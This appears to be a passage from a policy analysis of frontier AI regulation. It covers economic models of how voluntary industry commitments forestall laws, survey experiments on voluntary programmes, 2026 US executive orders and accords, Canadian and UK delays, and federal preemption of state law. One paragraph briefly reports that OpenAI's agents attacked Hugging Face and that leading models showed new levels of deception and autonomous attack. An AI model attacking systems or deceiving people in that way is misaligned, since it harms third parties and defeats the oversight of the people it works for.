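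A legislature could instead require developers to show that their standard is adequate. Since neither side can measure the risk precisely, whichever side has to prove its case will often lose. Putting the burden on developers could therefore keep useful and reasonably safe models off the market. But developers hold most of the evidence and can run more tests, so they are better able to meet that burden. As a middle course, the legislature could let the agency act on reasonable grounds for concern, without proof that the standard has failed.

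### A deadline and a default rule

The dresser law suggests a way to avoid much of this argument. A legislature could give the industry a year to produce a standard for frontier developers and write the conditions for accepting it into the statute. For example, the standard would have to:

- set danger thresholds that an outside evaluator can measure;
- stop developers from releasing a model that crosses a threshold until specified safeguards are ready;
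- require public notice before a developer raises a threshold.

A standard that met these conditions would bind every large developer. If no standard met them by the deadline, a default rule already written into the statute would take effect. The agency would first check each proposed standard against these conditions, which it could do before anyone was hurt and without having to show that current practice would cause a disaster.

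These conditions are less reliable than the ones for dressers. A laboratory can put 60 pounds of force on a drawer and see whether the dresser falls over, but an AI standard could meet all three conditions and still set its thresholds too high. The agency would therefore need the power to reject a threshold, and developers could challenge its decision in court. A binding rule would already be in force while people continued to dispute how much risk is acceptable.

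The default rule, which applies if no standard is finished, has to be strict enough that companies would rather finish one. If there is no default rule, they gain from delay. The EU had this problem when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards weren't ready. If the default is so strict that it would halt the industry, companies will expect legislators to suspend it before it takes effect.

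Congress could act quickly on toys because a usable text already existed. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is probably the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice. American legislators may not want to adopt a European text, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the chapter, so those companies would struggle to argue that it is unworkable.

A deadline has little effect without such a default. In the table-saw case, the Commission spent more than five and a half years on a step with a 12-month deadline, and more than eight years on one with a 60-day deadline. It could extend both deadlines and faced no consequences for doing so. The toy standard, by contrast, would have become binding even if the Commission had lost its quorum or its chairman had opposed the standard.

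An automatic rule can also lock in a mistake, so the agency needs a way to update it. The 2008 act, as amended in 2011, provides one for infant products. When a private body revises a standard and notifies the Commission, the new version normally becomes binding after 180 days, unless the Commission decides within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. An AI agency with a small staff might miss a weak revision in those 90 days. A safer rule for frontier AI would let revisions that tighten a threshold take effect automatically and require the agency's approval for any that loosen one.

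## A model of why firms regulate themselves before a law arrives

A duty of deference helped the saw manufacturers hold off a binding rule. Even without such a duty, an industry can forestall a law if its voluntary measures satisfy the people who would otherwise campaign for it. Economists modelled this in the late 1990s, mostly for pollution. Their models explain why a company would pay for protections that no law requires, and when the people a law would protect end up better or worse off.

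### Three versions of the theory

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled an industry of identical firms whose customers dislike both pollution and high prices. The game, which their 1998 working paper describes in detail, has three stages:

1. The firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, possibly none.
2. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise. If they do, they pay a fixed cost, both sides lobby, and the government sets a compulsory level that depends on what each side spends.
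3. The firms produce and sell their goods.

Consumers have to spend money to get a law, so they will settle for a voluntary cut smaller than the compulsory one, and firms can take advantage of this. If organising is very expensive, firms offer nothing, because nobody will organise. As organising gets cheaper, firms have to offer more. If it gets cheap enough, the offer needed to keep consumers from organising may cost so much that firms would rather fight the law.

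*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models agreements between polluters and a regulator. The two sides negotiate first, and if they fail, a law follows with some fixed probability. The companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), finds that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that benefits both. A more likely law generally means a stricter agreement, and if the law is likely enough, the agreement may be as strict as is best for society.

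*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) added activists who can boycott a firm. Its model is dynamic, so the timing of what the firm, the activists and the regulator do also matters. Without an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit from this private pressure at the firms' expense. With an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to head off public rules, and they gain while activists lose.

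### A worked illustration

This example is simplified, and its numbers don't describe any real industry. Suppose a law would give campaigners protection worth *B*. A campaign for the law costs them *k* and succeeds with probability *p*. Before the campaigners decide whether to go ahead, the firms promise protection worth *v*, which they will provide even if a campaign fails.

Campaigners who stay home get *v*. Campaigners who fight get *B* if they win and *v* if they lose, and pay *k* either way, so on average they get *pB* + (1 − *p*)*v* − *k*. Staying home is at least as good when

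*p*(*B* − *v*) ≤ *k*

The left side is what they can expect to gain from a campaign beyond what the firms have already promised. The smallest offer that keeps them home is therefore

*v* = *B* − *k*/*p*

If this is zero or less, the firms don't need to offer anything. With *B* = 60, *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 20, the offer is 60 − 40 = 20.

Whether the firms want to make the offer depends on what it costs them. Suppose each unit of protection costs them one unit of money and they spend nothing on lobbying. The table shows how the result changes with a campaign's cost and chance of success.

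| Situation | *p* | *k* | Smallest sufficient offer | Firms' expected cost if they offer nothing | Firms' cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 30 | Make the offer |
| Cheaper campaign | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 30 | Face the campaign |
| More likely law | 0.8 | 20 | 35 | 48 | Make the offer |
| Less likely law | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Do nothing |

When a campaign costs only 5, the firms would have to offer 50 to prevent it. They would do so only if a political fight cost them at least 20 on top of the expected cost of the law.

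Making campaigns cheaper can therefore hurt campaigners. If a campaign costs 16 and has an even chance of success, the firms offer 28 and the campaigners accept. If the cost falls to 14, the firms would have to offer 32, which is more than the 30 they expect to lose in a fight, so they offer nothing. The campaigners then fight and expect to gain 30 − 14 = 16 instead of 28. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that governments should be careful about subsidising consumer groups, but their warning depends on the firms keeping their promises.

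### When a promise is better than a campaign

In the starting case, a campaign against firms that have promised nothing is worth 30 − 20 = 10 to the campaigners, and a kept promise is worth 20. The promise is worth more because the campaigners would still have it if they campaigned and lost. This makes campaigning more attractive than it was before the promise, and the firms have to match that higher value.

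Maxwell and colleagues prove a similar result for their fuller model: if firms forestall a law, both they and consumers are better off than if the firms had done nothing and the consumers had lobbied. The proof requires that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. Voluntary cuts make consumers less eager to lobby and firms more eager to resist, so the government requires less. But its requirement falls by less than the firms have already cut, so total protection rises.

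This changes if firms break their promises. If campaigners trust a promise of 20 and the firms keep only 40% of it, the campaigners get 8, which is less than the 10 they could have expected from a campaign. They break even if the firms keep half.

In this illustration, the break-even share always equals *p*, the chance that a campaign would have succeeded, because a campaign without a promise is worth *pB* − *k* and the smallest sufficient offer is that amount divided by *p*. If a campaign had an 80% chance of success, the firms must keep at least 80% of what they promise. An unreliable promise therefore does the most damage when a law was likely to pass.

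### Promises that nobody can enforce

Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary cuts are binding. Their examples include a cleaner technology built into a factory and a logging company that sells an environmental group the right to decide how it harvests trees. Most voluntary agreements do not bind firms in these ways. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) therefore assumes that the only penalty for breaking an agreement is the law that the agreement had prevented.

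That penalty comes later, so a firm gives it less weight. Suppose keeping a promise costs a firm 20 now, and breaking it would bring a law that costs the firm 30 next period, including lobbying. A patient firm that values next period's costs at 90% of today's counts the law as a cost of 27, so it keeps the promise. An impatient firm that values them at 60% counts it as 18, so it breaks the promise. It may still sign, with no intention of complying, because signing postpones the law.

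Lobbying affects the value of a voluntary agreement in two opposite ways. If firms can easily influence the legislature, the law they are trying to avoid will be weak, which makes an agreement look better by comparison. But firms are also more likely to break the agreement if the penalty is only a weak law. Glachant found that some agreement is always better than the law when enforcement is perfect, but that either can be better when it is imperfect.

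Some AI safety measures come close to being binding in Maxwell and colleagues' sense. A company that has spent heavily on securing its model weights is unlikely to remove those protections. A promise to pause development is less binding because it requires almost nothing of a company until it applies, and keeping it may then mean losing a lead over competitors. Developers in a close race probably also resemble Glachant's impatient firm, since falling behind hurts them now and a new law might take years. S.B. 53 makes promises like the one to pause only somewhat more binding, since companies can revise their frameworks.

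### Promises that the public can't judge

All these examples assume that campaigners can judge the value of a firm's promise, which is reasonable for some kinds of pollution. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the public can look up the amounts. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 of these chemicals, whose total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required this. Releases per dollar of goods were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution affects membership.

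This supports the idea that firms do more when they face a greater threat of regulation. It doesn't show that publishing the figures caused the decline, because nobody had collected them before 1987. Firms may also have cut releases to please customers or because cleaner technology became available.

Frontier AI has no measure comparable to pounds of chemicals, and even the 53% average for the White House commitments measures disclosure, not the share of promises kept. The subject also takes expertise to understand, which makes campaigning more expensive and reduces how much companies need to offer. If *k* rises from 20 to 25 in the starting case, the offer falls from 20 to 10.

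Distrust doesn't solve this problem. Suppose campaigners can't check promises, so they assume that firms do only 40% of what they promise. To prevent a campaign, firms must now promise 50, which campaigners will count as 20. A firm that intends to keep the whole promise would pay 50, so it would rather face a campaign at an expected cost of 30. A firm that intends to keep only 40% would pay 20, so it would make the promise. Unverifiable promises therefore favour companies that don't mean them. Honest developers should want disclosure rules and outside audits, as long as these are good enough to distinguish them from the other companies.

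### Getting every company to join

Suppose five equal firms share the offer of 20, so each pays 4. If one drops out, the offer falls to 16. A campaign now has an expected gain of 0.5 × 44 = 22 and costs 20, so the campaigners fight. The firm that left faces a 50% chance of a law that would cost it 12, an expected cost of 6, so it would have done better to pay the 4. But if it expects the others not to pay, it would have to provide all 20 itself and will prefer to risk the law, so the firms need some confidence that the others will pay.

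In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms are more tempted to leave because cuts by the other firms also soften the law that a free-rider would face. Firms that can't cooperate can still forestall a law, but only where organising is more expensive for consumers. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that free-riding makes an agreement less likely. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports survey experiments in which voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when a whole industry joined.

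The frontier AI industry is small enough to coordinate. Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments together, and the leading American developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But voluntary commitments can be strong enough to prevent a campaign for a law without reducing the risk much, because a single careless developer can still cause a catastrophe.

Maxwell and colleagues conclude that antitrust law should let firms coordinate their voluntary cuts, because coordination makes beneficial self-regulation more common. For AI, this argument is stronger for an agreement with terms that outsiders can check, because coordination also helps an industry forestall a law with promises it won't keep.

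### A threat that changes

Promises can make a law less likely. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) points out that Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of legislation as fixed. In its own model, a regulator can raise that probability, for example by gathering evidence and persuading legislators, and does so until the benefit no longer justifies more effort. The benefit depends on how much better the law would be than what the firm already does, so the regulator puts in less effort when the firm regulates itself.

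In their model, early self-regulation is harmful if the regulator later negotiates a voluntary agreement. The firm's early measures weaken the threat that gives the regulator its bargaining power, so the regulator gets a worse deal. If the regulator can only legislate, self-regulation improves welfare. If the chance of a law is fixed and the regulator can affect only how strict it is, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare.

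Something like the harmful sequence may have happened before the Seoul summit. Three companies had already published frameworks when governments negotiated commitments that let each company set its own danger thresholds. But there is no evidence that the governments would have obtained stronger commitments if the companies had published nothing, and the existing frameworks may have made the summit's text easier to write.

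The danger is greater when firms can withdraw their promises. Suppose the firms in the starting case promise 20, the campaigners stand down, and the chance of a law then drops from 50% to 20%. A new campaign would have an expected value of 12 but cost 20, so the firms could cancel the whole promise without provoking one. The campaigners would end up with nothing, although a campaign at the beginning would have had an expected net value of 10.

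The threat of AI regulation has also changed quickly. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, after federal policy had turned against regulation, and paused the release of new advanced models in November, when California was suing OpenAI. This fits the idea that companies promise more when a law is likely, but a few events can't establish the cause. The security incidents of 2026 also gave companies direct evidence that their models were dangerous.

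### People who don't campaign

In the starting case, the campaigners accept a promise worth 20 because it saves them the cost of a campaign. A bystander who would benefit from the law but never campaigns has no such cost to save. The promise is worth 20 to the bystander and a campaign is worth an expected 30, so the promise leaves the bystander worse off than a campaign would, even if the firms keep it completely.

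This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers if the firms spend nothing on lobbying. They then make an offer only when it costs them less than the law they expect, and such an offer also provides less protection on average. Bystanders can gain when a political fight would be expensive for the firms. Suppose a fight would cost the firms 10 and a campaign would cost the campaigners 12. The firms then have to offer 36, which is less than the 40 they would expect to lose in a fight and more than the 30 bystanders would expect to get from one. Bystanders who dislike risk may also prefer a smaller protection that is certain to an even chance of a larger one.

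Maxwell and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that all consumers are identical and share the cost of organising. They still find that campaigns produce less protection than would be best for society, partly because each consumer hopes others will do the lobbying. So when they find that promises beat campaigns, they are comparing promises with an outcome that is already worse than the best one for society.

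For frontier AI, a few advocacy groups and researchers do most of the campaigning, but a catastrophe could harm almost anyone. People in other countries would benefit from a good Californian law but can't vote for it. Campaigners may care about these people, but they have limited time and money, so a firm's promise that lets them move on to another issue can look better to them than it is for everyone else. A regulator negotiating for the public could correct this if it counts everyone's interests and can credibly threaten legislation.

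### Lower costs and later laws

Egorov and Harstad found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. To change the illustration slightly, suppose a regulator will pass the law without any campaign, and the law provides protection worth 60 a year but costs the government 15 a year to administer. The regulator will accept any voluntary measure worth at least 45. The 15 saved goes to the firms, and activists get 45 instead of the 60 the law would have given them.

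Activists can lose from self-regulation when the regulator is ready to act without a campaign, because firms then only have to promise enough to satisfy the regulator, who also considers administrative costs. Activists gained in the starting case because only a campaign could produce a law, so firms had to promise enough to satisfy them.

In 2025, the US federal government didn't want to regulate AI, so any promise campaigners won from a company by private pressure was probably a gain. California's legislature was ready to act, and there the same promise could have lost them part of a law. Egorov and Harstad (2015) found in an earlier version of their paper that a boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator, but makes public regulation more likely when there is one. Campaigners in California may therefore have had more reason to press legislators to act than to press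 companies over the wording of their policies.

The delay arises at least partly because a regulator who thinks firms may act on their own has a reason to wait. If the regulator in the example waits two years and the firms do nothing, the government saves 30 and the public loses protection worth 120. The regulator can't know beforehand whether the firms will act, and firms can encourage it to wait by announcing they are working on a standard.

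California's law took effect almost two and a half years after the White House commitments. Nobody knows how much of that time was due to the commitments. In the illustration, every year of waiting does the same harm. For frontier AI, a year of waiting does more harm if models become much more dangerous during it, and less if regulators use it to find out which rules work.

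## Evidence on whether voluntary programmes reduce demand for law

In models of forestalling, a company's promise makes a law less likely because somebody stops demanding it. Researchers can test part of this by telling only some people about a promise, then asking everyone how much they want a law. The published experiments cover topics such as pesticides, plastic and eggs, and their results conflict.

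### When a whole industry joins

The best-known experiments are in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University. They tested voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental laws. They reached the activists with help from the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. Their survey of officials served as a pilot for CivicPulse, a panel of people who work in American local government.

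Participants read about programmes in which companies agreed to limit some harm to the environment, and gave their views on much stricter government rules, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink and a complete ban on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less interested in the strict rules.

The effect depended on how many companies took part. The 2017 working paper reported that it appeared only when nearly all companies in an industry joined. The published article makes the weaker claim that it was strongest when all of them joined. A promise by half an industry would do nothing to reduce demand for a law under the first wording, but might reduce it a little under the second.

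The activists' answers are the most relevant to the models, because in the models campaigners decide whether a law is worth fighting for. Even these committed environmentalists became less interested in strict rules when offered a modest promise.

However, these experiments tested support for drastic rules. Someone who stops supporting a ban on all plastic packaging after hearing that companies will use less of it might still support a deposit on bottles. Similarly, company safety frameworks might reduce support for requiring a licence for every frontier model without reducing support for a law like S.B. 53.

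### When a company goes first

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested whether a promise can instead increase demand for law. They asked how people's support for a law changes after companies have adopted the practice it would require. The American Bar Foundation's description of the research project, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, gives the example of McDonald's, which decided to stop selling eggs from caged hens. A customer who hears this might think the problem is being solved without a law, or she might conclude that cages are bad enough to ban and that a ban wouldn't put companies out of business.

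In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that a company's announcement that it will voluntarily follow a rule can raise support for a law imposing that rule, but that the effect depends on a person's politics. Later researchers summarised the increase as moderate and strongest among conservatives. This makes sense if people who distrust regulation are reassured when a large company accepts the rule by choice. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could cite corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

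The two sets of experiments may be compatible. Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws that went far beyond what companies had promised, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that required what companies were already doing. A promise could raise support for a law that requires what was promised and lower support for anything stricter. If that is right, voluntary commitments would favour laws that codify them, which is roughly what happened in California and New York.

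### A larger test

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports results that are hard to reconcile with that explanation. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance goals.) The paper describes two experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to resemble the American population. The plans for both were registered in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards.

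The first experiment tested whether Coca-Cola's real promises about plastic waste affected support for a bill to put a refundable deposit on bottles. The researchers randomly decided whether participants read about the promises, and whether they were told that Coca-Cola supported the bill, that it opposed the bill, or nothing about its position. The promises had no significant effect on support for the bill. They improved people's opinion of the company but didn't make its position on the bill more persuasive.

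For the second experiment, the researchers chose conditions in which opinions should be easy to move. They returned to neonicotinoids because the Stanford team had found its largest effect there and few people have firm views on the subject. Participants read real marketing material about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, backed by the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, to give people who wanted to oppose it a respectable reason.

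Support for regulation rose slightly. People who had read about Walmart rated the laws about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who hadn't, and a comparison of each person's own answers showed an increase of about 5 points. One of the three laws in the study was a full ban, so a promise doesn't always reduce support for a law that goes further.

Kim and colleagues think the overall effect was small because two reactions partly cancelled out. People who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose a law, and this belief was associated with more support for one. They also thought that someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. The data fit this explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result because the researchers randomised only what people read, not what they came to believe.

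They also repeated the Stanford team's test of an industry-wide promise and found no effect across all participants. Among those who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, a drop that was only marginally significant. People who pass such a check may also differ from those who don't, for instance by paying more attention to politics.

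| Experiment | Who made the promise | Law that participants judged | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* | Some or all of an industry | Strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging | Fell, most when all companies joined |
| Dana and Nadler | Companies that had changed a practice | A law requiring that practice | Could rise, depending on people's politics |
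| Kim and colleagues, first experiment | Coca-Cola | A deposit on bottles | None detected |
| Kim and colleagues, second experiment | Walmart | Two insecticide bans and a labelling rule | Rose by 3 to 5 points out of 100 |
| Kim and colleagues, repeat of the Stanford test | A whole industry | Limits on insecticides | None overall |

The experiments consistently show that a promise by a single company does little to reduce the public's demand for a law, and may increase it. Their results conflict on promises by a whole industry. The larger and later test should probably count for more as evidence of how voters react, but Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the experiments on activists and officials, whose reactions matter most in the models.

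### What a survey can't show about a legislature

Participants in these experiments give their opinion minutes after reading a short text, whereas a legislature decides over months while companies, campaigners and party leaders try to influence it. Most voters have no view on most bills, so a law can fail without any change in public opinion because a committee chairman has other priorities.

Promises could also affect a law in ways the public never sees. Legislators may be more receptive to a company with a published safety framework, or campaigners may spend their limited time pressing companies to improve their frameworks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide little evidence on either possibility. The Stanford team's survey of officials is more relevant, but officials face no political consequences for how they answer a questionnaire.

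Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI, though it would be easy to design. Researchers could show one group the Seoul commitments, show a second group the same text with evidence that companies have weakened their frameworks, and show a third group nothing. They could then ask all three groups about a disclosure law, compulsory audits and a power to block releases, to see whether the commitments reduce support only for the stricter measures. Including legislative staff as well as voters would be useful, since staff draft the bills.

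The results for plastic and pesticides may not carry over to AI. People can picture a plastic bottle, and many already have an opinion about it, but few have heard of a capability threshold. A promise about a threshold might therefore sway them more, or mean nothing to them. AI companies have also tended to make promises jointly. For joint promises, the Stanford team found the strongest effect, but Kim and colleagues found almost none.

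### The American programme of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the United States started a voluntary programme for frontier AI, and demands for a binding law grew soon afterwards. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, told federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model scores above a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no tests for help with biological weapons.

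The order also rules out reading this part as authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release. That limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. If the order forestalled such a law, it did so by making one seem less necessary.

Companies had some influence on the terms. According to The Washington Times (2026), an earlier draft would have invited developers to give the government 90 days of access, and the industry was reportedly unhappy with that length. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google and Microsoft were among the companies that had already agreed, in May, to let the government examine their models.

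The administration finished the framework by its August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the tests and thresholds were classified. The framework itself wasn't classified, but the White House still hadn't published it more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the programme also left out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

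It is debatable whether this programme was really voluntary. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reported that an export-control order in June had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its best models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told 高 that a company could not really refuse to cooperate once the White House considered its model a security risk. Coca-Cola made its promises about plastic without comparable government pressure, so the experiments are a poor guide to how people would react to the federal programme.

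The programme doesn't seem to have satisfied the people who wanted a law. Senator Bernie Sanders argued for legislation on the grounds that the programme was voluntary, and said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Before the companies met officials in August to discuss the framework, five Democratic senators asked the White House to work with Congress on clear public rules instead of changing instructions. By then, members of the House had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside verification.

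In September the Senate seemed close to producing its own bill. On the 10th, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that went well beyond the June order. On the 16th, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders. They welcomed the companies' voluntary agreements as progress but argued that these would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

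The talks stalled before the end of the month. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a new voluntary accord. Each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and create a board committee to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*). Its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law "over time".

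### Why the sequence doesn't settle the matter

A voluntary accord was signed just as a Senate bill was failing, but the dates make it doubtful that the accord forestalled the bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) was published early on 29 September, before the executives signed. Almost two weeks earlier, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that the chance to legislate before the November midterm elections was nearly gone. The senators may have known that an accord was coming, but the election calendar and the president's opposition would probably have been enough to stop the bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) listed lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation as obstacles.

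It is just as hard to show that the June order increased demand for a law. Sanders had called for a moratorium on building data centres before the order existed, so its weakness gave him a new argument for something he already wanted. Alarming news in the months after June may also have increased demand. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, and the UK's AI Security Institute warned that leading models were showing new levels of deception and autonomous attack. The campaign groups began their September letter with these incidents and accounts from whistleblowers. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, attributed the cooperation between Republicans and Democrats to panic about AI.

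Demand for a law may therefore have risen despite the voluntary programme, but by less than the incidents alone would have raised it.

The accord may also have resulted from the threat of legislation. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reported that the signing came as calls mounted for tighter guardrails. Companies and a president who oppose a law have good reason to offer an alternative when it starts to look likely. The models predict that companies will make promises at such times, but whether those promises work is a separate question.

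Comparing demand for law across subjects might reveal more than comparing it across dates. The June programme covered the cyberattack abilities of closed models and left out biological weapons and open models. If it reduced demand for a law, members of Congress should have lost more interest in compulsory cyber testing than in rules on the subjects it left out. However, the summer's worst incidents were cyberattacks, which would increase demand for cyber testing and could hide the programme's effect.

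### Canada and the United Kingdom

California, New York and the EU adopted frontier AI rules after companies had made voluntary commitments. Canada and the UK encouraged similar commitments and planned legislation, but neither had a law for frontier models at the end of 2025. A study of only the first three would therefore make it seem that commitments normally lead to laws.

In June 2022 Canada's government introduced Bill C-27, which included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act for "high-impact" systems. It then published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, to apply until the act came into force. Companies that signed, including the Canadian developer Cohere, agreed to assess risks, test their systems against attack and work on ways to detect AI-generated content.

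The code doesn't seem to have weakened the government's interest in a law. About two months after publishing it, the responsible minister proposed amendments that would have extended the act to general-purpose systems. The bill then spent more than a year in committee, where critics called it vague and said the government had consulted too few people. It died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The next government appointed a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said he would put less emphasis on regulation and wouldn't bring the old act back in the same form.

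Companies could still commit to Canada's temporary code, but the bill meant to replace it had failed. The code may have made it easier for the new government to wait, because the government could point to something already in place. But the bill failed mainly because a minority government ran out of time, which could have happened without the code.

The UK case better supports the suspicion that voluntary commitments forestall law, because its government had the votes to pass one. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the party won a very large majority. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to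 make the companies' voluntary agreements binding.

No bill appeared that year. In 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had held the bill back partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. It later reported that they had delayed it by at least another year to produce a broader bill that also covered copyright.

The voluntary system may have made this delay easier for the government. Its AI Security Institute was already testing models before release because companies had agreed to let it, so a law requiring access would have added less than it would for a regulator that had none. A strict law might also have damaged the institute's cooperation with the companies. This resembles the model in which a regulator puts less effort into legislation because companies already do part of what the law would require.

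But British reluctance to regulate began before the companies made their promises. The Conservative government set out a policy of relying on existing regulators in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. Before the Bletchley Park summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the UK would not rush to regulate, since it made no sense to write laws for something people didn't yet fully understand. Labour then promised a binding law even though the UK had a working voluntary system, and hesitated only after American policy turned against regulation.

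Ministers' private reasons for each delay would be better evidence than another survey of voters, but the UK normally keeps its cabinet papers closed for twenty years. If ministers told each other that the companies were already cooperating, the promises helped to forestall a law, whereas if they talked mostly about Washington, the promises were just a convenient excuse for delay.

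## Federal bills that would override state frontier AI laws

The governments of Canada and the UK could avoid a frontier AI law by waiting, because neither country had one. But three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have already passed such laws. Congress could respond by requiring roughly what companies already do and forbidding states to require more. Practices that began as voluntary commitments would then become the upper limit on state requirements.

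Companies wrote safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 California required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. A House bill from July 2026, which Congress hasn't passed, uses the same words and would bar states from adding their own requirements on the same subjects.

### How federal law overrides state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Courts recognise three kinds of preemption:

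- *Express preemption*: Congress writes into a statute which state laws it overrides, and courts decide how far the words reach.
- *Field preemption*: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for the states. Nuclear safety is the standard example. A state may refuse a new reactor because it costs too much, but not because the state thinks it unsafe.
- *Conflict preemption*: a company can't obey both laws, or the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve.

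Suppose a state requires an outside laboratory to test every frontier model before release, while federal law only requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can obey both by publishing and following its framework and paying for the tests. The developer must do both if the federal law is a floor, but the state's requirement is void if the federal law is a ceiling that covers testing.

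The result is harder to predict if Congress writes nothing about state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. The federal rule at the time let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Supreme Court held five to four that the government had wanted manufacturers to have that choice, so the lawsuit failed. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over a drug label that the federal regulator had approved, because it treated the federal requirements as a minimum.

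A federal law built on company frameworks would be open to the *Geier* argument because it would let companies choose their own safeguards. A developer could tell a court that Congress meant to leave outside testing to the developer's judgement. Legislators who want the law to set a minimum that states can exceed should therefore say so in the statute.

### What S.B. 53 does about other governments

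S.B. 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. This clause changes little, since federal law would override the act anyway. Another clause, which exempts developers where the act strictly conflicts with their contracts with a federal agency, has more effect because an ordinary contract couldn't override state law by itself.

The act also bars Californian cities and counties from enforcing any rule adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore can't require outside testing either. California restricted its cities for much the same reason that members of Congress now give for restricting California. But California's statute also created enforceable duties, which some of the federal proposals did not.

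### The December 2025 order

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and contained no safety duties for developers. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue, for instance, that a state law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal law. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

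A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge. The order therefore also asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and states' own purchases of AI. The White House sent its recommendations in March 2026, but S.B. 53 remains in force.

### The Great American AI Act

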